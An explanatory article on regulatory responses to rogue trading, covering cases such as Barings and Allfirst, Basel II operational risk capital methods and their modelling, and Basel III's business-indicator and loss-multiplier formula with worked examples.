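# Regulatory responses to rogue trading: operational risk capital, trading controls and personal accountability for senior managers

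## What rogue trading is and how regulators can respond

Rogue trading is trading that exceeds a trader's authority and that the trader hides from the employer. Regulators mostly call it "unauthorised trading". The best-known case is Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, which collapsed in February 1995 because of losses that Nick Leeson had hidden in its Singapore office. Regulators have responded to such cases in three ways. They require banks to hold capital (shareholders' money) against such failures, they publish guidance on how to control a trading floor, and in Britain, since March 2016, they have held named executives personally responsible for the parts of a bank that they run. It is unclear how far these measures have reduced losses, or whether the British approach would work outside banking, for instance at the companies that develop the most capable AI models.

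### Where rogue trading begins

In rogue trading, a trader breaches the bank's limits on what to trade or how much to risk, and conceals the breach. A loss within those limits is an ordinary trading loss, and a breach that the trader admits is a disciplinary matter.

Barings is a clear example of rogue trading. The bank had authorised Leeson to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying futures (contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price on a later date) on one and selling them on the other at the same time. This carries little market risk, because a fall in prices loses the trader roughly as much on one exchange as it earns on the other. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), Leeson also made outright bets on Japanese shares and bonds for two and a half years and hid the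 losses in secret accounts.

JPMorgan's "London Whale" loss of 2012 is a borderline case of rogue trading. An investment office of the bank in London lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Managers knew about the strategy and had approved it, so the trading itself was not rogue. But as the losses grew, the desk valued its positions too favourably, so the case is better classed as authorised trading that went wrong and that some people then tried to hide.

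"Concealed from the employer" is also less clear-cut than it sounds. In *The Return of the Rogue* (2009), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec found it at least arguable that in many of these cases colleagues or superiors knew of the breaches or should have known, and at National Australia Bank there was direct evidence that superiors knew. At the Japanese bank Daiwa, senior managers learned of a trader's hidden losses and then hid them from American regulators.

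The main public cases are these:

| Year | Firm | Loss | How long concealment lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Barings | £827 million, or £927 million with the cost of closing the positions | about 2½ years |
| 1995 | Daiwa Bank | about US$1.1 billion | 11 to 12 years |
| 1996 | Sumitomo Corporation | US$2.6 billion | about 10 years |
| 2002 | Allied Irish Banks | US$691.2 million | about 5 years |
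| 2004 | National Australia Bank | A$360 million | mostly about 3 months, with some concealment from 2001 |
| 2008 | Société Générale | €4.9 billion | about 2½ years |
| 2011 | UBS | US$2.3 billion | nearly 3 years |

Daiwa acknowledged its loss in a 1995 Federal Reserve order, *In the Matter of The Daiwa Bank, Limited*. Prosecutors counted 30,000 unauthorised transactions over 11 years, according to Time's *A Blown Billion*, while regulators dated the start of the trading to 1983.

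Sumitomo was a trading company that marketed copper, not a bank. Time (2012) described a decade of concealment by its chief copper trader, Yasuo Hamanaka, and put the discovery in 1995, but the company disclosed the losses in June 1996. Sumitomo contended that the trades were unauthorised. In the CFTC's *In the Matter of Sumitomo Corporation*, the American futures regulator made no finding on that claim, but found that the trader had forged his superiors' signatures and kept records of speculative trades in personal notebooks.

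The dates of the rogue trading at National Australia Bank depend on which trades are counted. Krawiec dates the unauthorised trading by its four currency traders from 2001. The bank's finance chief placed the vast majority of the fictitious trades between October 2003 and mid-January 2004, according to *NAB scandal highlights op risks in trading, yet again*. The Irish Times reported in *NAB traders exploited loopholes* that the traders escaped detection for up to three months, until junior staff alerted management.

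### How a hidden position grows

Rogue trading can start with a small loss. According to Krawiec, Leeson's concealment reportedly began when he hid a new clerk's £20,000 loss in an error account, number 88888.

Suppose a trader hides a £20,000 loss and then makes an even-odds bet large enough to win it back. Half the time he recovers the loss. Otherwise he is £40,000 down and needs a bet twice the size. After *n* failed bets the hidden loss is £20,000 × 2ⁿ, and the chance of reaching it is 1 in 2ⁿ. Fifteen failures in a row have a chance of roughly 1 in 33,000 and produce a loss of about £655 million. Real traders don't double so exactly and their odds are rarely even, but the example shows how concealment and higher stakes turn a small certain loss into a probable recovery and a small chance of disaster. The public record consists of the disasters because the recoveries go undetected.

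Traders also have their own incentive to gamble. Krawiec points out that a trader who makes a large loss usually faces nothing worse than dismissal, which a trader who admits to a mediocre year may face anyway, while a successful gamble saves the job and the bonus.

Losses at Barings followed this pattern and grew quickly. The cumulative loss passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and stood at £827 million after the collapse on 26 February 1995, according to a statement to the House of Commons (Hansard, 1995). Barings' recorded capital was about £350 million, so the bank might have survived if someone had discovered the losses at the start of 1995. In early February Leeson had recovered that year's losses, but then every market he held positions in moved against him, and a quarter of the eventual gross loss came on a single day. The Reserve Bank of Australia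 concluded that supervisors who rely on banks' statistical returns will generally get no useful early warning of such losses.

Banks employ staff to catch rogue trading. The front office trades, and the back office confirms each trade with the other party, settles it and books it. A risk function, often called the middle office, compares the positions with the limits. At Barings in Singapore, Leeson ran both the trading and the back office, so there was barely any check on his trades. The official inquiry, quoted in The Independent, found a failure of "management and other internal controls of the most basic kind".

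Allied Irish Banks is more instructive, because its American subsidiary Allfirst had all three offices and John Rusnak, a currency trader in Baltimore, still got past them. The best account is the *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks* (2002), by the law firm Wachtell Lipton and the consultancy Promontory Financial Group, both hired by the bank. Rusnak lost heavily on the Japanese yen around 1997. To hide the losses, he recorded fictitious options, which are contracts that give their owner the right to buy or sell at a set price. He entered them in pairs, pretending to sell one option to an Asian bank and buy another from it for the same sum, so that no cash had to move. The option he claimed to have sold expired the same day and dropped off the books, which left the one he claimed to have bought listed for weeks as a valuable asset.

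Each office saw a fragment of this:

- The back-office employee who should have confirmed the trades left the pairs alone. They netted to zero, and phoning Tokyo or Singapore would have meant working in the middle of the night.
- The middle office calculated Rusnak's value at risk, a statistical estimate of the most he was likely to lose, partly from figures that came off his own computer. On paper he rarely exceeded his limit of $1.55 million.
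- His supervisor in the front office saw a profitable trader and defended him against questions.
- The finance staff noticed how much of the bank's balance sheet he was using, asked why, and accepted the supervisor's assurance that the strategy was fairly low-risk.

The cumulative loss grew from $89.8 million at the end of 1999 to $300.8 million at the end of 2000 and $674 million at the end of 2001. The scheme collapsed in early 2002, when a back-office supervisor insisted on calling the Asian banks, which had no record of the trades or did not deal in such options. Rusnak produced twelve written confirmations overnight, which investigators later found on his computer in a file labelled "fake docs".

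### Why a bank may spend too little on controls

Nothing in the Allfirst story required exotic technology to prevent; a phone call would have done it. So why do banks leave such gaps?

Managers often fail to challenge profitable traders partly because they can see each month's profits and who made them, but not the losses that good controls prevent. Barings managers acknowledged at one point that Leeson's supposedly low-risk business produced over 60 per cent of the group's worldwide derivatives revenue, but they did not ask how. In the last days of Rusnak's scheme, his supervisor warned that if back-office scrutiny drove Rusnak away, the lost profits would force job cuts in the back office.

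Krawiec goes further and argues that banks knowingly tolerate some evasion. Close surveillance requires expensive staff and systems, and it weakens the independence and appetite for risk that make traders profitable. She infers deliberate tolerance mostly from ignored warnings, which laziness and deference could also explain, but the banks in the table behaved much as a bank that knowingly tolerated evasion would.

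Regulation is normally justified by harm to outsiders, and the economist Charles Goodhart (2001), in *Operational Risk*, argued that rogue trading causes little of it. Losses from fraud fall on shareholders, managers and bondholders, who are best placed to prevent them. Depositors lost nothing at Barings. He also saw little danger of a run spreading to other banks, because nobody could guess which of them, if any, employed another Leeson.

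He did concede that the failure of a very large institution can shake distant markets, as Barings' collapse shook the Osaka futures market. Krawiec, writing during the 2008 financial crisis, could make a stronger reply because governments had just shown that they would intervene to stop big banks collapsing. Shareholders can lose no more than their stake, and creditors, deposit insurers and perhaps taxpayers bear any further losses. Of the seven firms in the table only Barings failed, so the argument based on harm to outsiders rests on a rare event, a hidden loss bigger than the bank can bear. Weak controls look cheap to shareholders partly because shareholders would not pay the whole cost of that event.

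A second gap is inside the firm, where managers whose pay depends on this year's profit bear little of a loss that surfaces in five years. Goodhart thought this was the real problem, and that regulators who wanted less fraud should control pay rather than capital.

### What each response is meant to do

A capital requirement is the minimum of shareholders' funds that a bank must have in relation to its risks. It governs how the bank is funded, not how much cash it holds. Suppose a bank has £100 of loans and securities, funded by £92 from depositors and lenders and £8 from shareholders. If it loses £5, the shareholders are left with £3 and no one else loses anything. If it loses £12, the shareholders are left with nothing and the remaining £4 of losses falls on depositors, lenders or whoever insured the deposits. More capital lets a bank absorb a larger loss before anyone other than shareholders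 is affected. Barings lost more than two and a half times its capital, so it would have needed a great deal more to survive.

Capital requirements are also supposed to make risk costly. Shareholders want a higher return than lenders do, so a bank that must finance a business with more shareholder money needs to earn more from it. This gives the bank a reason to improve its controls only if better controls lower the requirement, which means someone must be able to measure how good the controls are. Goodhart also worried that a bank under pressure to keep up its return on a larger capital base might turn to riskier or less scrupulous business.

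The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, founded in 1974, sets the international standards and meets at the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland. Its first accord, in 1988, dealt with credit risk, the danger that borrowers do not repay. A 1996 amendment added market risk, the danger that prices move against the bank. Rogue trading falls under operational risk, the danger of losses from failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. A rogue trader loses money when market prices move, but the bank never chose the exposure. The standards first covered operational risk in the second accord, Basel II.

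The committee cannot legislate, so member countries have to put its standards into national law. In Britain this is now largely the work of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, while the Financial Conduct Authority supervises how firms behave. Countries move at different speeds. The United States, for example, began phasing in Basel II only in January 2009, after several postponements.

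The committee's principles on cooperation between supervisors are not legally binding either, as the Daiwa case showed. Ricki Helfer, head of the American deposit insurer, told Congress in *Daiwa Bank and the Supervision of Foreign Banks* (1995) that Japan's finance ministry heard of the losses on 8 August 1995 but did not tell its American counterparts, who found out when the bank reported them on 18 September. The ministry later conceded that it had broken the spirit of the rules.

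**Guidance on controls** directly targets the concealment. Helfer's testimony lists standard precautions that are still a fair summary: keeping traders away from the accounting for their own trades, having someone independent send and record confirmations, revaluing positions, reporting limit breaches promptly, and reconciling each dealer's positions with the bank's every day. A fictitious trade has no real counterparty, so an independent confirmation will expose it.

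Examiners also pressed banks to make staff take two uninterrupted weeks of leave, because someone committing this kind of fraud usually has to be at the desk every day to keep the false records consistent. But a bank can agree to all this and carry on as before. In the early 1990s, Daiwa's New York branch told the Federal Reserve in writing that it had separated trading from the custody of securities, when it had not.

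**Personal accountability** rules target the executive who could have made the controls work. At Barings, Leeson nominally reported through several lines of management, and in hindsight no one had ultimate responsibility for watching him. If a rule makes one named person responsible for each area of a bank, that person can't claim that supervision was someone else's job, and the threat of a penalty gives them a reason to ask where improbable profits come from.

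Some theory supports penalising managers as well as traders. Norvald Instefjord, Patricia Jackson and William Perraudin's 1998 models of securities fraud suggested that heavier fines on dealers alone may not reduce fraud, because the firm expects the fines to deter dealers and so monitors them less. They therefore wanted regulators to be able to penalise managers at several levels, and Goodhart endorsed their conclusions.

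They also wanted firms to reward managers who uncover lapses. The Daiwa case suggests why, as its senior management learned of the New York losses on 24 July 1995 and ordered them concealed for almost two months. An executive who expects to be punished for any problem found in his area has a motive to look harder, but also to hide what he finds.

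## Basel II: capital held against operational risk

The Basel Committee published its first proposals for Basel II in June 1999, four years after Nick Leeson's trading losses brought down Barings, and the finished accord in June 2004. The committee had reasons besides Barings for adding a capital charge for operational risk, and those reasons had more influence on the rules.

### How operational risk became a category

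Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, wrote *The Invention of Operational Risk* (2003) while Basel II was still being negotiated. According to his history, the category began as whatever was left after credit risk and market risk. The term "operations risk" dates from 1991, but few people used it until the second half of the 1990s. Power looked through the annual reports of ten large banks, which he says were not a systematic sample, and found that only two had mentioned operational risk before 1998.

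Power also thinks the influence of Barings is overstated. In his account, the committee was already rethinking the 1988 accord, and Barings and Daiwa then served as examples of the risk it wanted to cover. Krawiec gives the scandals more weight. She traces the new rules to a belief that operational risk was growing, which she attributes to Barings and the attacks on the World Trade Center as well as to bank mergers, automation and outsourcing. But the attacks came in September 2001, more than two years after the committee first proposed the charge, so they can only have helped to justify it. Power makes roughly the same argument about Barings.

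Another reason for a separate operational risk charge was to maintain the total amount of capital in the banking system. The 1988 accord required capital of 8 per cent of a bank's assets, weighted by credit risk, and supervisors relied on this to absorb other losses too. Basel II was going to let banks with good credit models hold less, which would have removed this implicit allowance for other losses. The Federal Reserve and the other American agencies gave that as a reason for the separate charge, along with several large recent losses. Goodhart called the charge partly a "smoke-screen" for an add-on that would stop total capital from falling, and said the Basel Committee should be honest about this and impose a simple add-on.

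The way the committee chose the size of the charge supports him. In a fairly small survey, banks said they held about 20 per cent of their capital against operational risk, though each probably used its own definition. The committee started at 20 per cent of the existing minimum and later cut this to 12 per cent. According to Power, a trial run in 2002 was partly meant to check that total capital in the system would stay about the same.

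Even at 20 per cent, the charge at Barings would have been only about £70 million, less than a tenth of what Leeson lost.

### What counts as an operational loss

The Basel II definition of operational risk covers failures of processes, people and systems, as well as external events. It includes legal risk, such as fines and private settlements, but excludes the risk of a bad strategy or a damaged reputation. The January 2001 draft was wider, covering "direct or indirect loss", and the Basel Committee had not yet decided whether to count near misses. The committee's *Minimum capital requirements for operational risk* keeps the Basel II definition but replaces all the Basel II methods with a single formula.

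The committee also sorted losses into seven types. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019), a later edition of the same rules, gives examples of each:

| Loss type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Internal fraud | unauthorised trades, theft by staff, bribes |
| External fraud | robbery, forgery, hacking |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | discrimination claims, injuries at work |
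| Clients, products and business practices | aggressive selling, money laundering, market manipulation |
| Damage to physical assets | natural disasters, terrorism |
| Business disruption and system failures | software faults, power cuts |
| Execution, delivery and process management | data-entry errors, missed deadlines, disputes with suppliers |

Basel II places rogue trading under internal fraud, in a subcategory for "unauthorised activity" that covers deliberately unreported trades, loss-making trades of a type the bank has not authorised, and deliberate misvaluation of a position. Misvaluation is broader than rogue trading, since a trader can misvalue a position that the bank approved.

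When calculating its capital, a bank must treat operational losses related to market risk, such as a rogue trader's, as operational risk. But it treats operational losses related to credit risk, such as those from mishandled collateral, as credit risk if banks have traditionally recorded them that way.

### Three ways to calculate the charge

The simplest method is the basic indicator approach. The bank averages its gross income over the last three years, leaving out any year in which the figure was zero or negative, and holds capital equal to 15 per cent of that average. Gross income here means net interest income plus other net income, before operating expenses and provisions for bad debts. A bank with gross income of €20 billion a year for three years therefore holds €3 billion. According to the Basel Committee's *Basic indicator approach* (2019), the 15 per cent reflects the ratio between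 the capital the committee wanted the whole industry to hold and the industry's total income.

The standardised approach applies a different percentage to each of eight business lines, as the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* (2019) sets out:

- 18 per cent for trading and sales, corporate finance, and payment and settlement
- 15 per cent for commercial banking and agency services (holding securities for clients, for instance)
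- 12 per cent for retail banking, asset management and retail brokerage

If the bank earns €10 billion of its €20 billion income from retail banking and €5 billion each from commercial banking and trading, it holds €2.85 billion of capital: €1.2 billion for retail banking, €0.75 billion for commercial banking and €0.9 billion for trading. If it earns everything from trading, it holds €3.6 billion, more than it would hold under the basic indicator.

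Under the advanced measurement approach, a bank used its own model to calculate its capital requirement, if its supervisor approved. The committee let the bank design the model but required a 99.9 per cent confidence level over one year, which means enough capital to cover the operational losses of all but the worst year in a thousand. The bank also needed an independent operational risk department, regular reports of losses to its board, and at least five years of its own loss data (three when it first adopted the method). The model had to use these data, losses at other banks, experts' estimates of what could go badly wrong, and factors that reflected the quality of the bank's controls.

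The committee encouraged banks to move from the simple methods to the advanced one by rewarding them with a lower charge. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (2013) describes the lower charge as the general expectation, though some regulators limited how far it could fall. American regulators required the biggest banks, those with more than $250 billion of assets or $10 billion of foreign exposures, to use the advanced approach. This applied to about a dozen banks in early 2008.

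### How a bank modelled its losses

Many banks used what modellers call the loss distribution approach, which has the same structure as the models that actuaries use for insurance claims. It works as follows:

1. The bank sorts its past losses into cells, one for each combination of business line and loss type. Eight lines and seven types give up to 56 cells.
2. For each cell, it estimates how many losses a year will bring and how much that number varies.
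3. Separately, it estimates how large a single loss is likely to be, by fitting a curve to the sizes of past losses.
4. A computer then invents a year. It draws a number of losses, N, draws a size for each one, and adds them up: L = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N. After perhaps a million invented years, it ranks the totals. The total that only one year in a thousand exceeds is the capital for that cell.
5. The bank adds the cells together. If it can satisfy its supervisor that bad years in different cells don't usually coincide, it may hold less than the full sum.

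The number of losses is fairly easy to model because it tends to follow a predictable pattern. *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* (2021) attributes most of the instability in operational risk models to the choice of a curve for the size of losses.

However, the result depends on losses far larger than almost any in the data. Suppose a bank suffers 25 losses above €1 million a year, and their sizes follow a Pareto distribution, a standard curve for quantities with rare but enormous values. The chance that a given loss exceeds *x* million euros is 1 / *x*^α, where α is the tail index. A smaller α makes huge losses more common.

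With a curve like this, a disastrous year is almost always the work of one disastrous loss, and the other 24 or so hardly matter. In the language of *Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations* (2013), the tail of the sum and the tail of the maximum are of the same order. The bank can therefore skip the simulation and look for the single loss that it should expect once in a thousand years. It has 25 losses a year, so in a thousand years it has 25,000, and it needs the size that one loss in 25,000 exceeds:

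capital ≈ €1 million × 25,000^(1/α)

*Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) credits this "single-loss approximation" to Böcker and Klüppelberg. It is poor for mild distributions but good for heavy-tailed ones at high confidence levels, according to tests in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010). For the bank in the example it gives these results:

| Tail index α | How much rarer a loss becomes when it is ten times larger | Capital |
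|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32 times | €0.9 billion |
| 1.25 | 18 times | €3.3 billion |
| 1.1 | 13 times | €10 billion |
| 1 | 10 times | €25 billion |

So a bank that puts the index α at 1.25 holds about as much capital as it would under the basic indicator, and a bank that puts it at 1 needs more than its annual income. Five years of the bank's own data, the minimum that the rules required, would give only a rough estimate of α. With about 125 losses over that period, the standard error of the usual estimate, which is α divided by the square root of the number of losses, is about 0.11. An estimate of 1.25 is then compatible with values from about 1.03 to 1.47, and so with capital from about €18 billion down to €1 billion. This assumes that losses follow a Pareto curve, which the bank doesn't know.

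These values of α are plausible. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* reports evidence that losses at individual banks have a finite average but an infinite variance, which for a Pareto curve means an index between 1 and 2. When Marco Moscadelli of the Bank of Italy pooled the losses of many banks in *The modelling of operational risk*, even the average could appear infinite, which means an index of 1 or less. He used data the committee had collected, which covered more than 47,000 losses from 89 banks according to *Bank of Italy official posts op risk paper*.

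An infinite average loss means in practice that the average of the recorded losses never settles, because sooner or later a new loss outweighs all the earlier ones. A bank with finite assets can't literally have an infinite average loss, so Cirillo and Taleb (2017) proposed assuming a finite but very high upper bound on losses and calculating the average under that bound. The modeller then has to defend the choice of bound.

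Banks could not check their operational risk capital estimates against experience, because losses should exceed a 99.9 per cent limit in only one year in a thousand. A bank can test a model of daily market risk within a year or so, since losses should exceed a 99 per cent limit on two or three trading days a year. Giulio Mignola, in *Uphill struggle*, concluded that meeting the 99.9 per cent standard was "simply not possible".

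The committee knew that loss data were scarce. Its rules let a bank rely more on experts' scenarios where it had recorded few losses. But its own survey of practice, which Krawiec cites, found that some banks used no scenarios while others relied mainly on them, and the committee warned that banks with similar risks could hold different amounts of capital as a result. Data on losses at other banks were of limited help. Some researchers found that losses as large as $100 million might never become public, and a bank still had to judge whether it could suffer a loss like another bank's.

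### Whether the charge rewarded better controls

Better controls don't lower the charge under the basic indicator approach. If the bank with €20 billion of gross income spends an extra €50 million a year on back-office staff, it must still hold €3 billion, because gross income is measured before operating expenses. It could lower the charge by closing a profitable desk, since that would reduce its gross income.

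Fictitious profits raise the charge slightly, but only because they inflate the bank's income. A trader who invents €100 million of profit a year adds €15 million to the charge after three years. When the loss is discovered, income and the charge both fall, unless the bank books the loss as an irregular item, which the formula excludes.

Researchers have applied the formulas to two real cases. Krawiec reports that National Australia Bank's charge under the basic indicator would have fallen steadily from 2001 to 2004 and been at its lowest when the bank discovered the losses. At Allied Irish Banks, neither of the income-based methods would have picked up Rusnak's trading, since net trading income rose only slightly while he was hiding his losses. *Apra exec defends modifications* reports that Australia's bank supervisor rejected both income-based methods because they produced wide variations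 between banks that it could not readily tie to differences in operational risk. But its alternative for banks without their own models, a charge set as a percentage of assets, doesn't reward good controls either.

The committee answered that the reward lay in moving to a better method, since a bank had to improve its risk management to qualify. That gave banks a reason to reach the qualifying standard but little reason to exceed it. Even the first step, from the basic indicator approach to the standardised approach, could raise the capital requirement for a bank that earned most of its income from trading. Such a bank had to hold capital equal to 18 per cent of its trading income under the standardised approach, compared with 15 per cent under the basic indicator approach. The banks most exposed to rogue traders therefore had the least reason to move up.

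In principle, the advanced approach rewarded prevention. In the Pareto example, a bank that halves its number of large losses, from 25 a year to 12 or 13, cuts its required capital from €3.3 billion to €1.9 billion. But it can get the same cut without improving its controls, by raising its estimate of the tail index from 1.25 to 1.34, a change well within the margin of error. Krawiec warned that banks would "manage the model" in this way instead of managing the risk. A supervisor would find it hard to tell whether a bank had revised its estimate in good faith or to reduce its capital.

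Controls against rogue traders were especially hard to reward, because most banks have no large rogue trading loss on record and so can't show that their controls have reduced the number of such losses. The committee required models to take account of the quality of controls, but its survey found that very few banks had worked out how to quantify it. A very large loss, by contrast, affects capital immediately. If the bank in the example adds one loss of €4.9 billion to its five years of data, as much as Société Générale lost in 2008, its estimate of the index drops to 1.16 and its capital nearly doubles, to about €6 billion, but only after the loss has alerted managers to the problem.

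Capital also can't stop a position that the bank doesn't know about. A hidden trade carries no market risk charge, because the bank calculates that charge from the positions on its books. Krawiec suggests that this may give banks a motive to tolerate unauthorised trading, since they get the exposure without the capital and can later deny having known. She also expects the banks with the worst controls to be the least likely to assess themselves honestly, because the assessors are often the people who have been ignoring the warnings. At Allfirst, anyone seeking an opinion on the currency trading controls would have gone to the supervisor who was vouching for Rusnak.

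This is a strong argument against using the charge as an incentive, but the charge can still serve as a cushion. A bank with €3 billion set aside for operational risk can absorb a loss the size of Rusnak's without touching the capital it needs for its loans, whether or not the charge improved its managers' behaviour. Krawiec accepts the case for regulating operational risk but objects to the method. One alternative she discusses is a charge based on measures such as the ratio of back-office to front-office staff, or the share of pay that comes as bonuses. A bank could lower such a charge by improving its controls, although she admits that nobody has established how well these measures predict losses.

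### The industry's objections and the supervisors' reply

Banks disliked the charge from the start. Crabbe, who edited the magazine Risk at the time, writes in *The human condition* that it attracted more criticism than anything else in the Basel II package. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the trade body for derivatives dealers, tried and failed to have it removed. Critics commonly complained that regulators wanted a catch-all for whatever their credit and market rules had missed. One senior banker asked how anyone was supposed to calculate the risk of all the lights going out at once.

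Banks also pointed out that past losses are a poor guide to future ones if a bank tightens its controls after each loss. They wanted more credit for insurance, which under the final rules could reduce the capital charge by no more than 20 per cent, and then only under the advanced approach. This limit mattered little for rogue trading, because ordinary policies against employee fraud cover only fraud for personal gain, and a rogue trader usually loses the bank's money while trying to make it more. Lloyd's began to offer cover for rogue trading after Barings, but typically for only about £200 million. Banks with large fund management arms objected, and Goodhart agreed, that they would have to hold capital that independent fund managers did not, and might be driven out of the business.

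According to Power, practitioners also disagreed about the purpose of measuring operational risk. Some wanted to measure it as precisely as market risk. Others saw scores and capital figures as a way to get managers' attention, and thought internal controls mattered more.

The supervisors' best argument is close to the second camp's view. Before Basel II, most banks had no proper record of their operational losses, and the rules forced them to start one. In May 2001 the Basel Committee's *QIS 2* (2001) asked banks to report all such losses by business line and type, and banks later had to keep this record to use a model under the advanced approach. A bank would typically log every loss above around €10,000, with its date, cause and any money recovered. On this argument, the exercise could be worthwhile even if the capital figure was badly wrong, because managers would see where the bank was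 losing money and would have to report it to the board.

The argument is reasonable for the frequent, small losses that fill such a record, such as card fraud and processing errors, but weaker for rogue trading. In a 2004 exercise with 23 American banks, only four reported more than 2,500 losses above $10,000, and most of the reported losses were in a few business lines. Power noticed that banks tended to collect the data they could get, on losses of middling frequency and size, although events like Barings had been used to promote the project. A department that expects a higher charge for each loss it reports also has a reason to hide the loss or label it as credit or market risk.

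It is also hard to say how much of the change in banks the charge caused. By 1998, before the first proposals, half of the banks in an early Basel Committee survey had appointed an operational risk manager who was independent of the business lines. In 2009, Krawiec thought it too early to judge the results. She compared Basel II with other rules that let firms design their own compliance, for which the evidence is mixed. Factories that had to plan how to prevent pollution cut their toxic chemicals, but several studies of corporate ethics codes found little effect on conduct. The committee expected practice to improve with time, and in June 2011 it was still waiting for banks' methods to converge on a narrower range.

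Supervisors had a second reply, which didn't depend on the models. Basel II has three "pillars": minimum capital formulas, a review of each bank by its supervisor, and public disclosure. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2006), the full text of the accord, includes the bank's control environment in what a supervisor should assess during the review. A supervisor who found weak controls could demand more capital than the formula required, as some had done before Basel II. This comes much closer to giving banks the incentive that the formulas lacked, because the extra capital depends on the bank's controls and the bank can remove it by fixing them.

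Weak controls could raise a bank's capital requirement at once, but a bank with good controls had to wait for its losses to fall, or for permission to use its own model, to get a lower one. The committee was reluctant to score good controls directly because it doubted that the scores would be objective. The review also worked only if the supervisor could find out what a bank's controls were like, which the Federal Reserve had failed to do at Daiwa.

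## Basel III: one formula in place of banks' own models

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed abolishing the advanced measurement approach, the Basel II option that let banks calculate operational risk capital with their own models. The final standard of December 2017 replaced both this approach and the simpler Basel II methods with a single formula. The formula uses figures from a bank's accounts and, unless the national regulator decides otherwise, the bank's record of past losses. Regulators disagree mainly about whether past losses should count, which determines whether a rogue trading loss has much effect on a bank's capital requirement.

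### Why the committee gave up on models

The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) blamed the shortcomings of banks' own models on their complexity and on the wide variation in how banks built them. Outsiders comparing two banks' figures could not tell whether a difference came from the banks' risks or from their modelling.

This also damaged trust in banks' capital ratios. A bank reports its capital as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, which include its operational risk charge multiplied by 12.5 (the inverse of the basic minimum ratio of 8 per cent). An unreliable charge therefore makes the ratio unreliable. According to the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017), many people lost faith in the published ratios at the peak of the financial crisis, and a key aim of the new standard was to reduce excessive variation in risk-weighted assets.

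The Risk Accounting Standards Board is a private British body that works on ways to measure operational risk. Its *Comment on Operational Risk Measurement, Supervisory Evidence, and Forward-Looking Risk Sensitivity* (2026) supports removing banks' models from the minimum capital requirement. Like Krawiec, the board worries that banks would adjust their models to hold less capital.

One drawback of the new formula is that it has no input for a bank's controls. Under the advanced approach, a bank could in principle lower its charge by improving them. Now better controls can lower the charge only slowly, as the bank's loss record improves.

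### A charge based on size

The formula starts from the business indicator, a measure of how much business a bank does. Its three components cover interest, leases and dividends; services, such as fee-earning work; and financial gains and losses, including those from trading. Each component is a three-year average. For net items such as a year's trading result, the bank uses the absolute value, so a loss of €1 billion counts as much as a profit of the same size. Under Basel II, a trading loss reduced gross income and therefore the capital charge.

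The bank then applies rates that rise in bands, like those of an income tax: 12 per cent up to €1 billion, 15 per cent from €1 billion to €30 billion, and 18 per cent above that. A bank with a business indicator of €20 billion applies 12 per cent to the first €1 billion, which gives €0.12 billion, and 15 per cent to the remaining €19 billion, which gives €2.85 billion. The total of €2.97 billion is its business indicator component, or BIC.

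The rates depend on a bank's size, whereas in Basel II's standardised approach they depended on the line of business. A trading house and a retail bank with the same business indicator have the same BIC, even though only the trading house has many traders to supervise.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority defends the rising rates with evidence that size is the main factor distinguishing banks' operational risk, and that exposure to losses grows faster than the business indicator. Three respondents to its consultation said that some organisations, such as building societies, are both large and simple.

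A 2024 article in the ABA Banking Journal, published by the American Bankers Association, called the indicator a crude proxy and said the charge grossly overestimated extreme losses compared with banks' actual experience. The first complaint is fair, but the second is weaker because this capital is meant to cover losses that most banks have never had. Barings' loss history before Leeson, for example, would have suggested that it needed very little such capital.

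### How past losses change the charge

The second part of the formula is the internal loss multiplier. The bank takes its average annual operational losses over the last ten years and multiplies them by 15 to get its loss component, LC. Then:

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8)

capital = BIC × multiplier

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. If LC equals BIC, the expression in brackets equals e, whose logarithm is 1, so the bank holds capital equal to its BIC. The multiplier rises above 1 if losses push LC above BIC, and falls below 1 if LC is less than BIC.

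Suppose the bank with a BIC of €2.97 billion loses €0.2 billion a year. Its LC is €3 billion, its multiplier is almost exactly 1, and it holds about €3.0 billion in capital. Then a rogue trader loses €5 billion, roughly what Société Générale lost in 2008. This raises the bank's ten-year average annual loss to €0.7 billion and its LC to €10.5 billion, about 3.5 times BIC. The multiplier rises to about 1.50 and capital to about €4.4 billion.

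The same bank with other loss records would hold these amounts:

| Average annual losses over ten years | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.54 | €1.6 billion |
| €0.1 billion | 0.83 | €2.5 billion |
| €0.2 billion | 1.00 | €3.0 billion |
| €0.7 billion (0.2 plus one €5 billion loss) | 1.50 | €4.4 billion |
| €1.2 billion (0.2 plus two €5 billion losses) | 1.78 | €5.3 billion |

Because of the logarithm, each further loss of the same size adds less to the capital requirement. The first €5 billion loss adds nearly €1.5 billion, and the second adds less than €0.9 billion.

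A hidden rogue trading loss doesn't raise a bank's capital requirement, because the bank enters a loss in the record only when it books the loss in its accounts. Once the loss comes out, the bank must find another €1.5 billion of capital just after losing €5 billion, or shrink its business. The requirement stays higher until the loss drops out of the ten-year window.

This is a modest deterrent. If shareholders' money costs the bank 8 percentage points a year more than borrowing does, an extra €1.5 billion of capital costs about €120 million a year, or €1.2 billion over the decade. That raises the total cost of the €5 billion loss by about a quarter, to €6.2 billion. If the prospect of losing €5 billion didn't make managers check on a trader, the prospect of losing €6.2 billion probably won't either.

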